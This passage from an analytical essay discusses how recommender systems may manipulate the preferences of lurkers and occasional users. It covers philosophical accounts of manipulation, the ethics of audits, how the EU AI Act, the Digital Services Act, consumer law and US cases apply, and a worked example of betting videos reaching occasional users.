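Other accounts define manipulation as trickery or pressure. Videos that show only winning bets could trick people, and repeated notifications about tonight's odds could pressure them. To apply these accounts, an auditor would have to watch the videos and read the notifications, because the share of betting videos in a feed doesn't show whether the videos mislead anyone.

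The viewer is clearly harmed if they lose the rent money, but much less clearly if they spend £5 a week and enjoy the matches more. An auditor must also decide what to compare the viewer with, which is the same problem as choosing a "safe" baseline for a forecast. Harm cannot fully explain why manipulation is wrong, since people often object to manipulation that benefits them. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why it is wrong. It fails to respect people's autonomy, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about their lives. The second reason is especially strong for sporadic users, because the company knows least about them.

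### Autonomy

In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) holds that autonomy requires both liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity to act intentionally). Varshney argues that recommenders reduce liberty by controlling what people see, and often reduce agency because people seldom give informed consent and must usually accept a service's terms or not use it.

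Varshney proposes measuring autonomy with a psychological questionnaire, the Index of Autonomous Functioning. It covers how far people's actions fit their values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how well they resist control. Researchers have averaged its scores over groups to assess technologies for older people. Because people don't need to have rated any recommendations to answer it, it could include lurkers and sporadic users. To tell whether a feed reduces autonomy, an auditor would still need to randomly assign people to different feeds and compare their scores, because people who already feel less free may watch more videos. The index measures a general trait, so it might miss a change confined to one area, such as betting.

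The philosopher Sarah Buss rejects the idea that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulated people still make their own choices. The viewer, for example, decided to place each bet. Defenders of the autonomy account can reply that false beliefs or pressure make a choice less autonomous even when the person remains free to refuse.

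Influence can also support autonomy. Suppose someone has decided to give up gambling, and the app removes betting videos from their feed without telling them. This changes what they come to want, but it helps them keep to their own decision. It would still be better to ask them first.

### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that the answer in such cases depends on people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, a person may enjoy betting videos but wish they didn't, or wish they enjoyed mushrooms.

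For example, two viewers with identical feeds might take up betting in the same month. One had hoped to understand the odds their friends discussed. The other, who grew up with a parent who gambled, had wanted never to bet. The feed caused both changes, but only the second was unwelcome, and no viewing log or randomised trial could distinguish them without asking the viewers.

People may also care how their preferences change. The first viewer might be happy to learn about betting from friends but object to an app cultivating the interest for profit. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people about the likely effect of its recommendations, as film classifications warn about content. It could also show people the interests it has inferred and let them reject any that don't fit. Ashton and Franklin also consider it wrong for a system to prevent people from developing preferences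 they want to have.

Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could get around these safeguards by changing people's meta-preferences first. After a year of betting videos, the second viewer might say they are glad to have lost their old worries. An auditor should therefore ask people both before and after the change, without assuming that the later answer overrides the earlier one. Carroll and colleagues add that companies have a conflict of interest when people want to use their services less, and that it may be unethical to satisfy some meta-preferences, such as a wish to become more hateful.

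Even so, meta-preferences come closest to distinguishing the cases that the other tests treat as the same. Researchers can also survey people about their meta-preferences, including people who have never rated anything.

### Does giving no feedback create a special claim?

Rystrøm calls it ethically important to study preference manipulation among lurkers and sporadic users, citing Jannach and Adomavicius's *Recommendations with a Purpose* (2016). That paper does not discuss either group. Jannach and Adomavicius argue that companies and customers can want different things from a recommender, and list changing customers' behaviour "in desired directions" among companies' purposes. In one example, a shop recommends high-margin products, and customers keep making poor purchases because they assume the recommendations are the most relevant or popular items. Jannach and Adomavicius also call for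 richer data than explicit ratings, but not because ratings leave out people who give few or none. The conflict between companies' and customers' interests is a reason to worry about customers in general, but special concern for lurkers and sporadic users needs separate arguments.

A lurker who watches every night may not realise that the company treats finishing a video as a sign of interest, and so may never have knowingly told the system anything. But the company draws the same inferences about active raters, so the difference is one of degree. Sporadic users may have knowingly rated every video they saw, but the company still has to fill the gaps with other people's data. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014) describes a similar effect, the "tyranny of the minority", in which a company uses what a few people disclose about themselves to infer the same about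 others who share their more visible traits. For example, if football fans who rate videos also like betting, a football fan who has rated nothing may get betting videos too.

**They cannot correct it.** In Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok audit, skipping videos removed an interest from the feed less effectively than tapping "Not Interested". Lurkers can tap that button without posting anything publicly, so many of them could correct their feed but don't, or don't know how. Sporadic users may need months to correct theirs. If a betting feed takes about ten taps to leave, as the cooking feed did, and nearly half the videos are about betting, someone who watches 20 videos twice a year would see just under ten betting videos per visit. Leaving the feed would therefore take two visits, six months apart. But people who hardly use an app can usually give it up easily.

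**People who give no feedback count for nothing when researchers measure harm only among raters.** This is the most convincing of the three arguments, and it applies equally to both groups. About 14.95 million of the people in Rystrøm's Amazon data had no Barrier-to-Exit score. If a recommender harmed one in a thousand of them and none of the people with scores, it would harm nearly 15,000 people, and none of that harm would appear in the scores. For the argument to hold, people who give no feedback need only matter as much as everyone else. It places the duty on auditors and regulators as well as on the company.

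Giving no feedback does not in itself make a person vulnerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people with little power, or in financial or emotional desperation, may be easier to manipulate. A frequent rater who is deep in debt may be more vulnerable to betting videos than a statistician who finds them absurd and never rates anything. An auditor with limited resources should probably look first for people at risk from gambling, including those who never rate videos.

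### Four replies

Someone who gives no feedback may still watch every night and see many recommendations. Even people who use the system only occasionally can't be assumed to come to little harm. Harm need not be proportional to exposure, since one large bet can cost more than a year of small ones.

Another reply is that silence may be a choice. Ofcom's survey of UK adults suggests that some people stop posting because they worry about the consequences. But someone who chooses not to speak in public hasn't agreed to let a company change their tastes. When sporadic use is a choice, it can even count against the company. Someone may open an app only twice a month because they don't want to get hooked. Their restraint is evidence of a meta-preference, and a feed that turns them into a nightly viewer goes against it.

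Every recommender influences people, because it has to show them something. This matters most for sporadic users, for whom the company can do little better than guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence, that "nudges" are unavoidable, by comparing them to bumping into people in a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle anyone to push a rival out of the door. Likewise, an app has to show newcomers some videos, but it doesn't have to choose betting videos because betting is profitable.

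The hardest objection to answer is that measuring quiet people better means watching them more closely. The company already has detailed records of its lurkers, so the added intrusion comes from letting an auditor see those records. For sporadic users, an auditor would often have to collect new information, perhaps by tracking them across other services. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) explains that audits with real users draw on their existing profiles, browsing histories and the technical traces that identify their devices. Audits with simulated users avoid using this personal data, but their results may not apply to real people.

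Sampling reduces the conflict, because an auditor can represent everyone without observing everyone. However, people who stay silent to protect their privacy may also refuse to take part. If 400 people in a random sample of 1,000 refuse and the feed affected 20% of the other 600, the share affected in the whole sample could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. Auditors could persuade more people to join by asking a few survey questions instead of collecting their full viewing histories, though they would learn less about each person.

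### The ethics of the audits

Test accounts avoid collecting real people's data, but they involve deception, which researchers accepted long before recommender systems existed. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes a study from the early 1970s in which pairs of people posed as couples looking for a flat in 25 American apartment houses. Staff told 80% of the white couples that flats were available, but fewer than half of the couples from ethnic minorities. The staff had not consented, and the study wasted their time. Social scientists generally accept such studies because the risk is small and there is often no other way to document discrimination.

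Christian Sandvig argues that audits of online platforms should be even less controversial, since a large company will hardly notice a few fake accounts. Urman and colleagues reply that this leaves out the platform's users. It matters whom the researchers deceive. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) contrasts studies that deceive only a recommendation algorithm with a 2011 study in which 102 automated accounts connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users who did not know the accounts were fake.

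An account that only watches and likes videos can still affect other people, because the system uses that activity to make recommendations. An audit of betting videos could therefore help to spread them. Mosnar and colleagues limited this effect by running few accounts, undoing whatever actions they could afterwards, and concentrating on popular videos, where a few extra views make almost no difference. However, an audit that avoids obscure videos reveals less about how the system treats them. Urman and colleagues also warn against "poisoning the well". If people start to recognise researchers' accounts, they may change their behaviour and spoil later studies.

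Experiments with real users raise the question of consent more directly. People can't consent to an experiment they don't know about, but telling them its exact purpose may change how they behave. Well-intentioned interventions can also cause harm. In the Chinese short-video trial, reminders to go to sleep increased late-night use.

For betting, the most informative experiment would compare newcomers who receive the betting-heavy feed with newcomers who don't. Deliberately showing people more gambling content would be hard to justify. Removing it from existing viewers' feeds would be safer, but could miss a taste they had already acquired. Randomly giving some newcomers the company's ordinary feed and others a version with fewer betting videos would be better. Nobody would see more betting content than they otherwise would, and researchers could ask everyone at the start whether they wanted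 to take up betting.

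## What does the law forbid, and what evidence does it call for?

No EU law forbids a recommender system from changing what people want. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that lead people into seriously harmful decisions, and consumer law bans unfair practices that distort people's choices. The Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to find and reduce serious risks in their own recommenders, even without proof of manipulation. Evidence from system-level audits is most useful under this last law, which is the basis of the main EU cases of 2026.

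### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its definition of an AI system includes software that infers from data what to recommend. Article 5 lists banned practices. Point (a), which has applied since February 2025, has five main elements, and a regulator must establish all of them:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
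- **Material distortion:** the techniques aim to change behaviour substantially, or have that effect.
- **Impaired decision:** they appreciably reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
- **Significant harm:** the result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
- **Person or group:** the system may affect one person or many, and the harm may fall on them or on others.

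The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, added a ban on AI "nudification" apps and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Neither change concerns point (a) or point (b), which protects certain vulnerable people.

The technique is probably the hardest element to prove against a recommender. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in 2025, do not bind courts but show how regulators are likely to read the ban. The Commission classifies personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and reflects users' preferences and controls. It also considers a music service that matches songs to listeners' moods unlikely to cause significant harm, as long as the service avoids playing too many depressing songs. Adapting a feed to the viewer is therefore not enough to breach the ban. In the betting example,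 a regulator might need to show that the app had learned to send betting videos to people just after a loss, when they were most likely to keep betting to win the money back.

The ban doesn't require intent. The Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, and cites Carroll, Chan and colleagues' paper on manipulation. But it excuses incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate precautions against likely harm. The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

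To prove distortion, a regulator must show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. A randomised experiment is the best way to find out what they would otherwise have done. The experiment wouldn't prove that their ability to decide was impaired, though, because people who learned a lot about odds might also bet more. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on one's behaviour. A survey of what viewers understood would help to establish whether they had this knowledge.

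The effect does not need to have happened yet. Regulators can use scientific knowledge and information about how a system affects people in real life to show that the distortion and harm are reasonably likely. A forecast based on a company's logs could therefore count as evidence, although a court might give it little weight if its assumptions are untested.

Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission advises regulators to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. Harm from causes the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee doesn't count, so a regulator would have to separate the feed's effect from other influences, such as a viewer's friends taking up betting.

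When a system affects a targeted group, regulators normally ask how it would affect an average member. The European Commission lets them examine specific individuals instead if the manipulation is too personalised for an average to be informative. This matters for recommenders because opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as they largely did in the audit of 14 personas on X.

Point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but not proof that someone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Heavy debt can qualify as such a situation. Loneliness does not, because anyone may experience it, and being a lurker or a sporadic user would not qualify either.

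The fine for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Researchers can still study manipulative recommendations in a laboratory, because the Act exempts research before a system's release. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

### Does the final Act cover preference change?

The Commission's original draft banned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argued that the draft should take account of research on how preferences change, and of psychological differences that make some people easier to influence. They also proposed treating lost time and the loss of an unmanipulated opinion as harms.

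The final Act addresses part of this criticism. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the European Parliament sought to cover manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. The Commission's guidelines also mention influence on people's values, opinions and beliefs. A regulator can therefore use evidence that someone's preferences changed to explain how a system led them to a harmful decision.

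A changed preference alone is not a breach. Even if a court accepted the evidence that X's algorithm had changed some people's political opinions, the regulator would still have to identify a manipulative technique, an impaired decision and significant harm. Point (b) lists only a few vulnerabilities, although point (a) can cover techniques that exploit other weaknesses. Whether these limits leave a gap depends on which account of manipulation one accepts. A ban on every unwanted change in taste would be very hard to enforce, because every recommender has some influence.

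### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates online platforms, such as TikTok or a marketplace with outside sellers. These services store material from their users and spread it publicly. The Act generally does not cover a shop that sells only its own stock, and small companies are exempt from many of its rules. The strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU.

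Six of its duties matter most here, and the last four apply only to very large platforms and search engines:

- **Interface design (Article 25):** a platform may not deceive or manipulate people through its interface, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.
- **Recommender transparency (Article 27):** its terms must explain the main criteria behind its recommendations, why they matter, and any options for changing them.
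- **Non-profiled option (Article 38):** it must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated assessment of a person from their data.
- **Systemic risk (Articles 34 and 35):** at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on these risks, it must assess serious risks from its service, including its recommenders, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.
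- **Independent audits (Article 37):** it must pay for a yearly outside audit of its compliance and give the auditor access to the necessary data.
- **Researchers' data access (Article 40):** it must give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU, subject to safeguards for security and trade secrets.

The rule on interfaces does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. It clearly applies to misleading buttons, but it is less clear whether the ranking of videos is part of an "interface". An auditor who finds that a recommender makes betting more appealing could rely more directly on the rules on systemic risk, which cover serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, public health, elections and the rights of children. These rules apply to foreseeable as well as actual effects, and do not require proof that the company used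 a manipulative technique.

The duty to offer a non-profiled feed is simpler to check. An auditor could train one test account on thrillers and another on cookery, switch both to the non-profiled option and compare their recommendations. If the thriller account still received mostly thrillers, the platform would have to explain why. Passing this test would not show that the option undoes earlier shaping. On X, for example, the chronological feed still contained posts from conservative accounts people had followed while using the algorithm.

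Data access could address the greatest weakness of the Amazon study, which had no record of what anyone saw. Since detailed rules took effect in October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request data that platforms do not publish. A researcher could ask TikTok how many betting videos it showed to people who opened the app fewer than five times in a year, without asking for any ratings. Article 40 does not require a platform to run new experiments, so evidence of cause and effect may still depend on experiments the company has already run.

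### Lurkers count as active recipients

The Act's definition of an active recipient includes anyone "exposed to information" that the platform hosts and displays. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that viewing or listening is enough, so someone who watches TikTok every night without liking anything counts as much as someone who posts daily. The main exclusion is for people who only come across a platform's content through another service, for example in search results.

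Suppose an app has 20 million monthly users who post and 30 million who only watch. Both groups count as active recipients, so the app has 50 million and the strictest rules apply. If only people who posted counted, it would have 20 million and those rules would not apply.

The definition gives less weight to sporadic users. Platforms report a monthly average over six months, so a person who opens the app in only one month adds one sixth of a person to the reported figure. Thirty million such people would add five million. They still count under the law, but most of them get no Barrier-to-Exit score.

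This definition determines which platforms face stricter duties, not how they must sample people when they assess risks. But Article 34 does not limit the assessment to people who rate, post or hold an account. Regulators would have good reason to ask a company that relied on a metric covering one user in 300 what it knew about the other users.

### Average and vulnerable consumers

Consumer law covers services that the Digital Services Act leaves out, such as an ordinary bookshop. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading, aggressive and other unfair practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Buying a thriller is a transactional decision, and later interpretation has extended the term to continuing to use a service.

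The average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The Commission notes in its AI Act guidelines that this isn't a statistical test, so a regulator does not have to prove that a practice changed the choices of any particular percentage of customers. Courts judge how a typical person would probably react, and can use behavioural research to do so. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that an average consumer may have cognitive biases.

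If a company aims a practice at a particular group, the test becomes the practice's effect on the average member of that group. A similar rule protects an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the company could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. These grounds for vulnerability do not include giving no feedback. Sporadic users could still count as a targeted group if, for example, a shop designed a special feed to win back people who had stopped visiting.

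On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new test of vulnerability would include any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a person's judgement. Recent bereavement or serious debt might qualify. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. They also point out that the proposal would write into law the view that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which would help regulators challenge designs that take people's time without selling them anything.

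The proposal would also ban all companies that deal with consumers from using manipulative interfaces, and the Commission could fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements. People would be able to switch off endless scrolling and autoplay, but critics quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* object that these features would stay on by default. One of them, the Belgian politician Kathleen Van Brempt, argues that an "off" switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on users. The objection seems especially strong for sporadic users, who have little reason to learn an app's settings.

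None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. Under the proposal, it would apply a year after it entered into force.

### What regulators and courts have decided

Recent cases are at very different stages, and most have not produced a final ruling.

| Case | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| X, misleading checkmarks and researchers' data access (EU) | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Commission decision, which courts can review |
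| TikTok, addictive design (EU) | Finding of a breach, February 2026 | Preliminary |
| Meta and Google, negligence (Los Angeles) | $6 million in damages, March 2026 | Jury verdict; both companies said they would appeal |
| Meta, addictive design (EU) | Finding of a breach, July 2026 | Preliminary |
| Meta, harm to children (US states) | Up to $17.1 billion, August 2026 | Settlement; Meta denied the allegations |
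| TikTok, "rabbit holes" (EU) | Finding of a breach, November 2026 | Preliminary |

The Commission fined X partly because its paid blue checkmarks could mislead people about whether X had verified an account. The fine did not concern X's recommender.

The February finding against TikTok concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the evidence as TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to questions, along with scientific research and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction. The Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long children spent on it at night. A company can measure both even for lurkers. TikTok called the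 findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

In its July finding, the Commission criticized Facebook and Instagram on similar grounds. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", but the legal basis for the finding is open to challenge. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce systemic risks but does not name addictive design as one of them, so the companies will probably contest the scope of that duty.

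The November finding comes closest to preference shaping. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more people interact with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that European officials said they had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials also said that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but had not analysed them properly or introduced adequate safeguards.

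The finding is about exposure and its effects on mental health. The Commission does not claim that TikTok made people want sad videos, and the Act does not require it to prove that. Dittmer (2026) notes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that the finding closely matches two Amnesty International studies of how the feed can draw children who engage with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Outside audits can thus point regulators towards a problem, even if a finding against a company also relies on internal documents.

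Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*, a Romanian news report, says the Commission suggested that TikTok give more weight to what users say they want, make its controls easier to reach, test its algorithm regularly and perhaps stop using watch time to choose videos. The Commission also warned that tapping "Not Interested" may not be enough to change a feed. In Kaplan and colleagues' audit, the button worked well on cooking videos, although some topics returned once accounts began watching them again. TikTok rejected the Commission's findings as inaccurate.

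Dropping watch time would affect lurkers most, since it may be the main data TikTok has on them. A lurker could no longer end up with a feed of sad videos merely by watching a few to the end. But TikTok might then show lurkers whatever was popular among people who like and share videos, giving those people more influence over what lurkers see.

### Feed laws and lawsuits in the United States

In 2023, 42 state attorneys general took legal action against Meta, alleging that its algorithms deliberately pushed users into "rabbit holes" to keep them engaged, as The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023) reported. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 47 states and the District of Columbia up to $17.1 billion in a settlement, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). No court had established the allegation by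 then.

The settlement could still produce useful evidence. It requires Meta to offer young users a non-personalised feed and bring in an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources", who can also communicate with the attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). If Meta shared the data, researchers could compare young people who chose the new feed with those who did not, but the two groups would probably differ in other ways. Reminding a randomly chosen group of young users about the feed would give a fairer comparison.

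In the Los Angeles case, a woman who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine sued Google and Meta. Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet* reports that jurors voted ten to two that the companies were negligent. The verdict concerned whether the services' design harmed one person, so it does not establish how recommenders affect users in general.

California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for children unless a parent consents. In broad terms, both define such a feed as one that uses information about the user or their device to select or rank posts. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law but blocked a rule about displaying like counts. That same month, New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules for the state's law.

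To apply these definitions, a regulator has to show what data the feed uses, but does not have to prove that the feed changed or harmed anyone. Comparing the feeds of two test accounts that watched different videos could provide much of the evidence. The definitions also protect young lurkers, because a viewing history is information about a person even if they have never tapped a button.

### Which evidence fits which rule

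| Rule | User-level score | Test accounts | Randomised experiment | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | At most a reason to investigate | What the system showed, and how it adapted | Whether people made different decisions or suffered harm | The technique, foreseeable harm and precautions |
| Interface design | Little use | Misleading or obstructive screens | Whether a design changed choices | Why the company chose the design |
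| Recommender transparency | No use | Whether the feed responds as described | Rarely needed | The criteria the system really uses |
| Non-profiled option | No use | Whether past behaviour still affects the feed | Rarely needed | The data the option uses |
| Systemic risk | A possible warning sign | Exposure to harmful material | The size of an effect, including in small groups | What the company knew and did |
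| Unfair practices | Little use | Misleading recommendations | Whether a practice is likely to change decisions | Whom the company targeted |
| US state feed laws | No use | Whether the feed depends on viewing history | Not needed | The data the feed uses |

Barrier-to-Exit is weak evidence under all of these rules. It doesn't measure what the system showed people or whether they made a harmful decision, and it covers only active raters.

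Internal documents are useful under every rule because the law often depends on what a company could foresee and what it did about it. But they cannot replace an experiment for showing whether people changed. An engineer's email saying that a new feed "will get people hooked" is good evidence of the company's aims, but the engineer may have been wrong about the effect. Companies have reasons to publish only reassuring results, so regulators should also ask for abandoned and unreleased trials.

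### An effect found only among occasional users

Suppose a video app has 50 million monthly users in the EU, of whom 45 million watch often and 5 million open it only a few evenings a month. The company randomly gives some people its ordinary feed and others a feed with fewer betting videos. After a year, it asks both groups whether they bet every week:

| Users | Ordinary feed | Fewer betting videos | Difference |
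|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (45 million) | 4% | 4% | 0 points |
| Occasional (5 million) | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| Everyone | 4.2% | 4% | 0.2 points |

Even an effect of 0.2 points means about 100,000 extra people bet every week, all of them occasional users. If one in ten loses more than they can afford, the feed seriously harms 10,000 people.

The company should first check that the result isn't a fluke. With 1,000 occasional users in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about one point, so a two-point difference would only just be statistically significant. If the company had compared many groups of users, one such result could easily be due to chance. A second trial, planned in advance with 10,000 occasional users on each feed, would estimate the difference to within about 0.6 points.

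Even if the effect holds up, a case under the AI Act would be difficult. The trial shows that some people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and heavy gambling losses could be significant harm. But it does not show that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired people's ability to decide. The regulator would need internal documents or further tests to show, for instance, that the system had learned to exploit people who knew little about betting. Point (b) would apply only if the system exploited a listed vulnerability, such as serious debt.

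Under consumer law, the company could argue that the feed had no effect on the average user. The regulator would have a better case if the company had aimed the feed at occasional users, because the test would then be the effect on the average member of that group, but 94% of them do not bet every week. The test is not statistical, so this figure is not decisive. The regulator would still have to explain what was unfair about the feed, and videos that showed only winning bets would help it do so.

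The rules on systemic risk fit the case best. All 5 million occasional users are active recipients because they watch videos every month. The company now has evidence of a serious risk to their well-being, and the small average effect across all users would not be a reasonable excuse for ignoring it. Article 35 lists testing and adapting a recommender as possible remedies. The company could stop recommending betting videos to people who had not asked for them, then repeat the trial among occasional users to check that the extra betting had disappeared.
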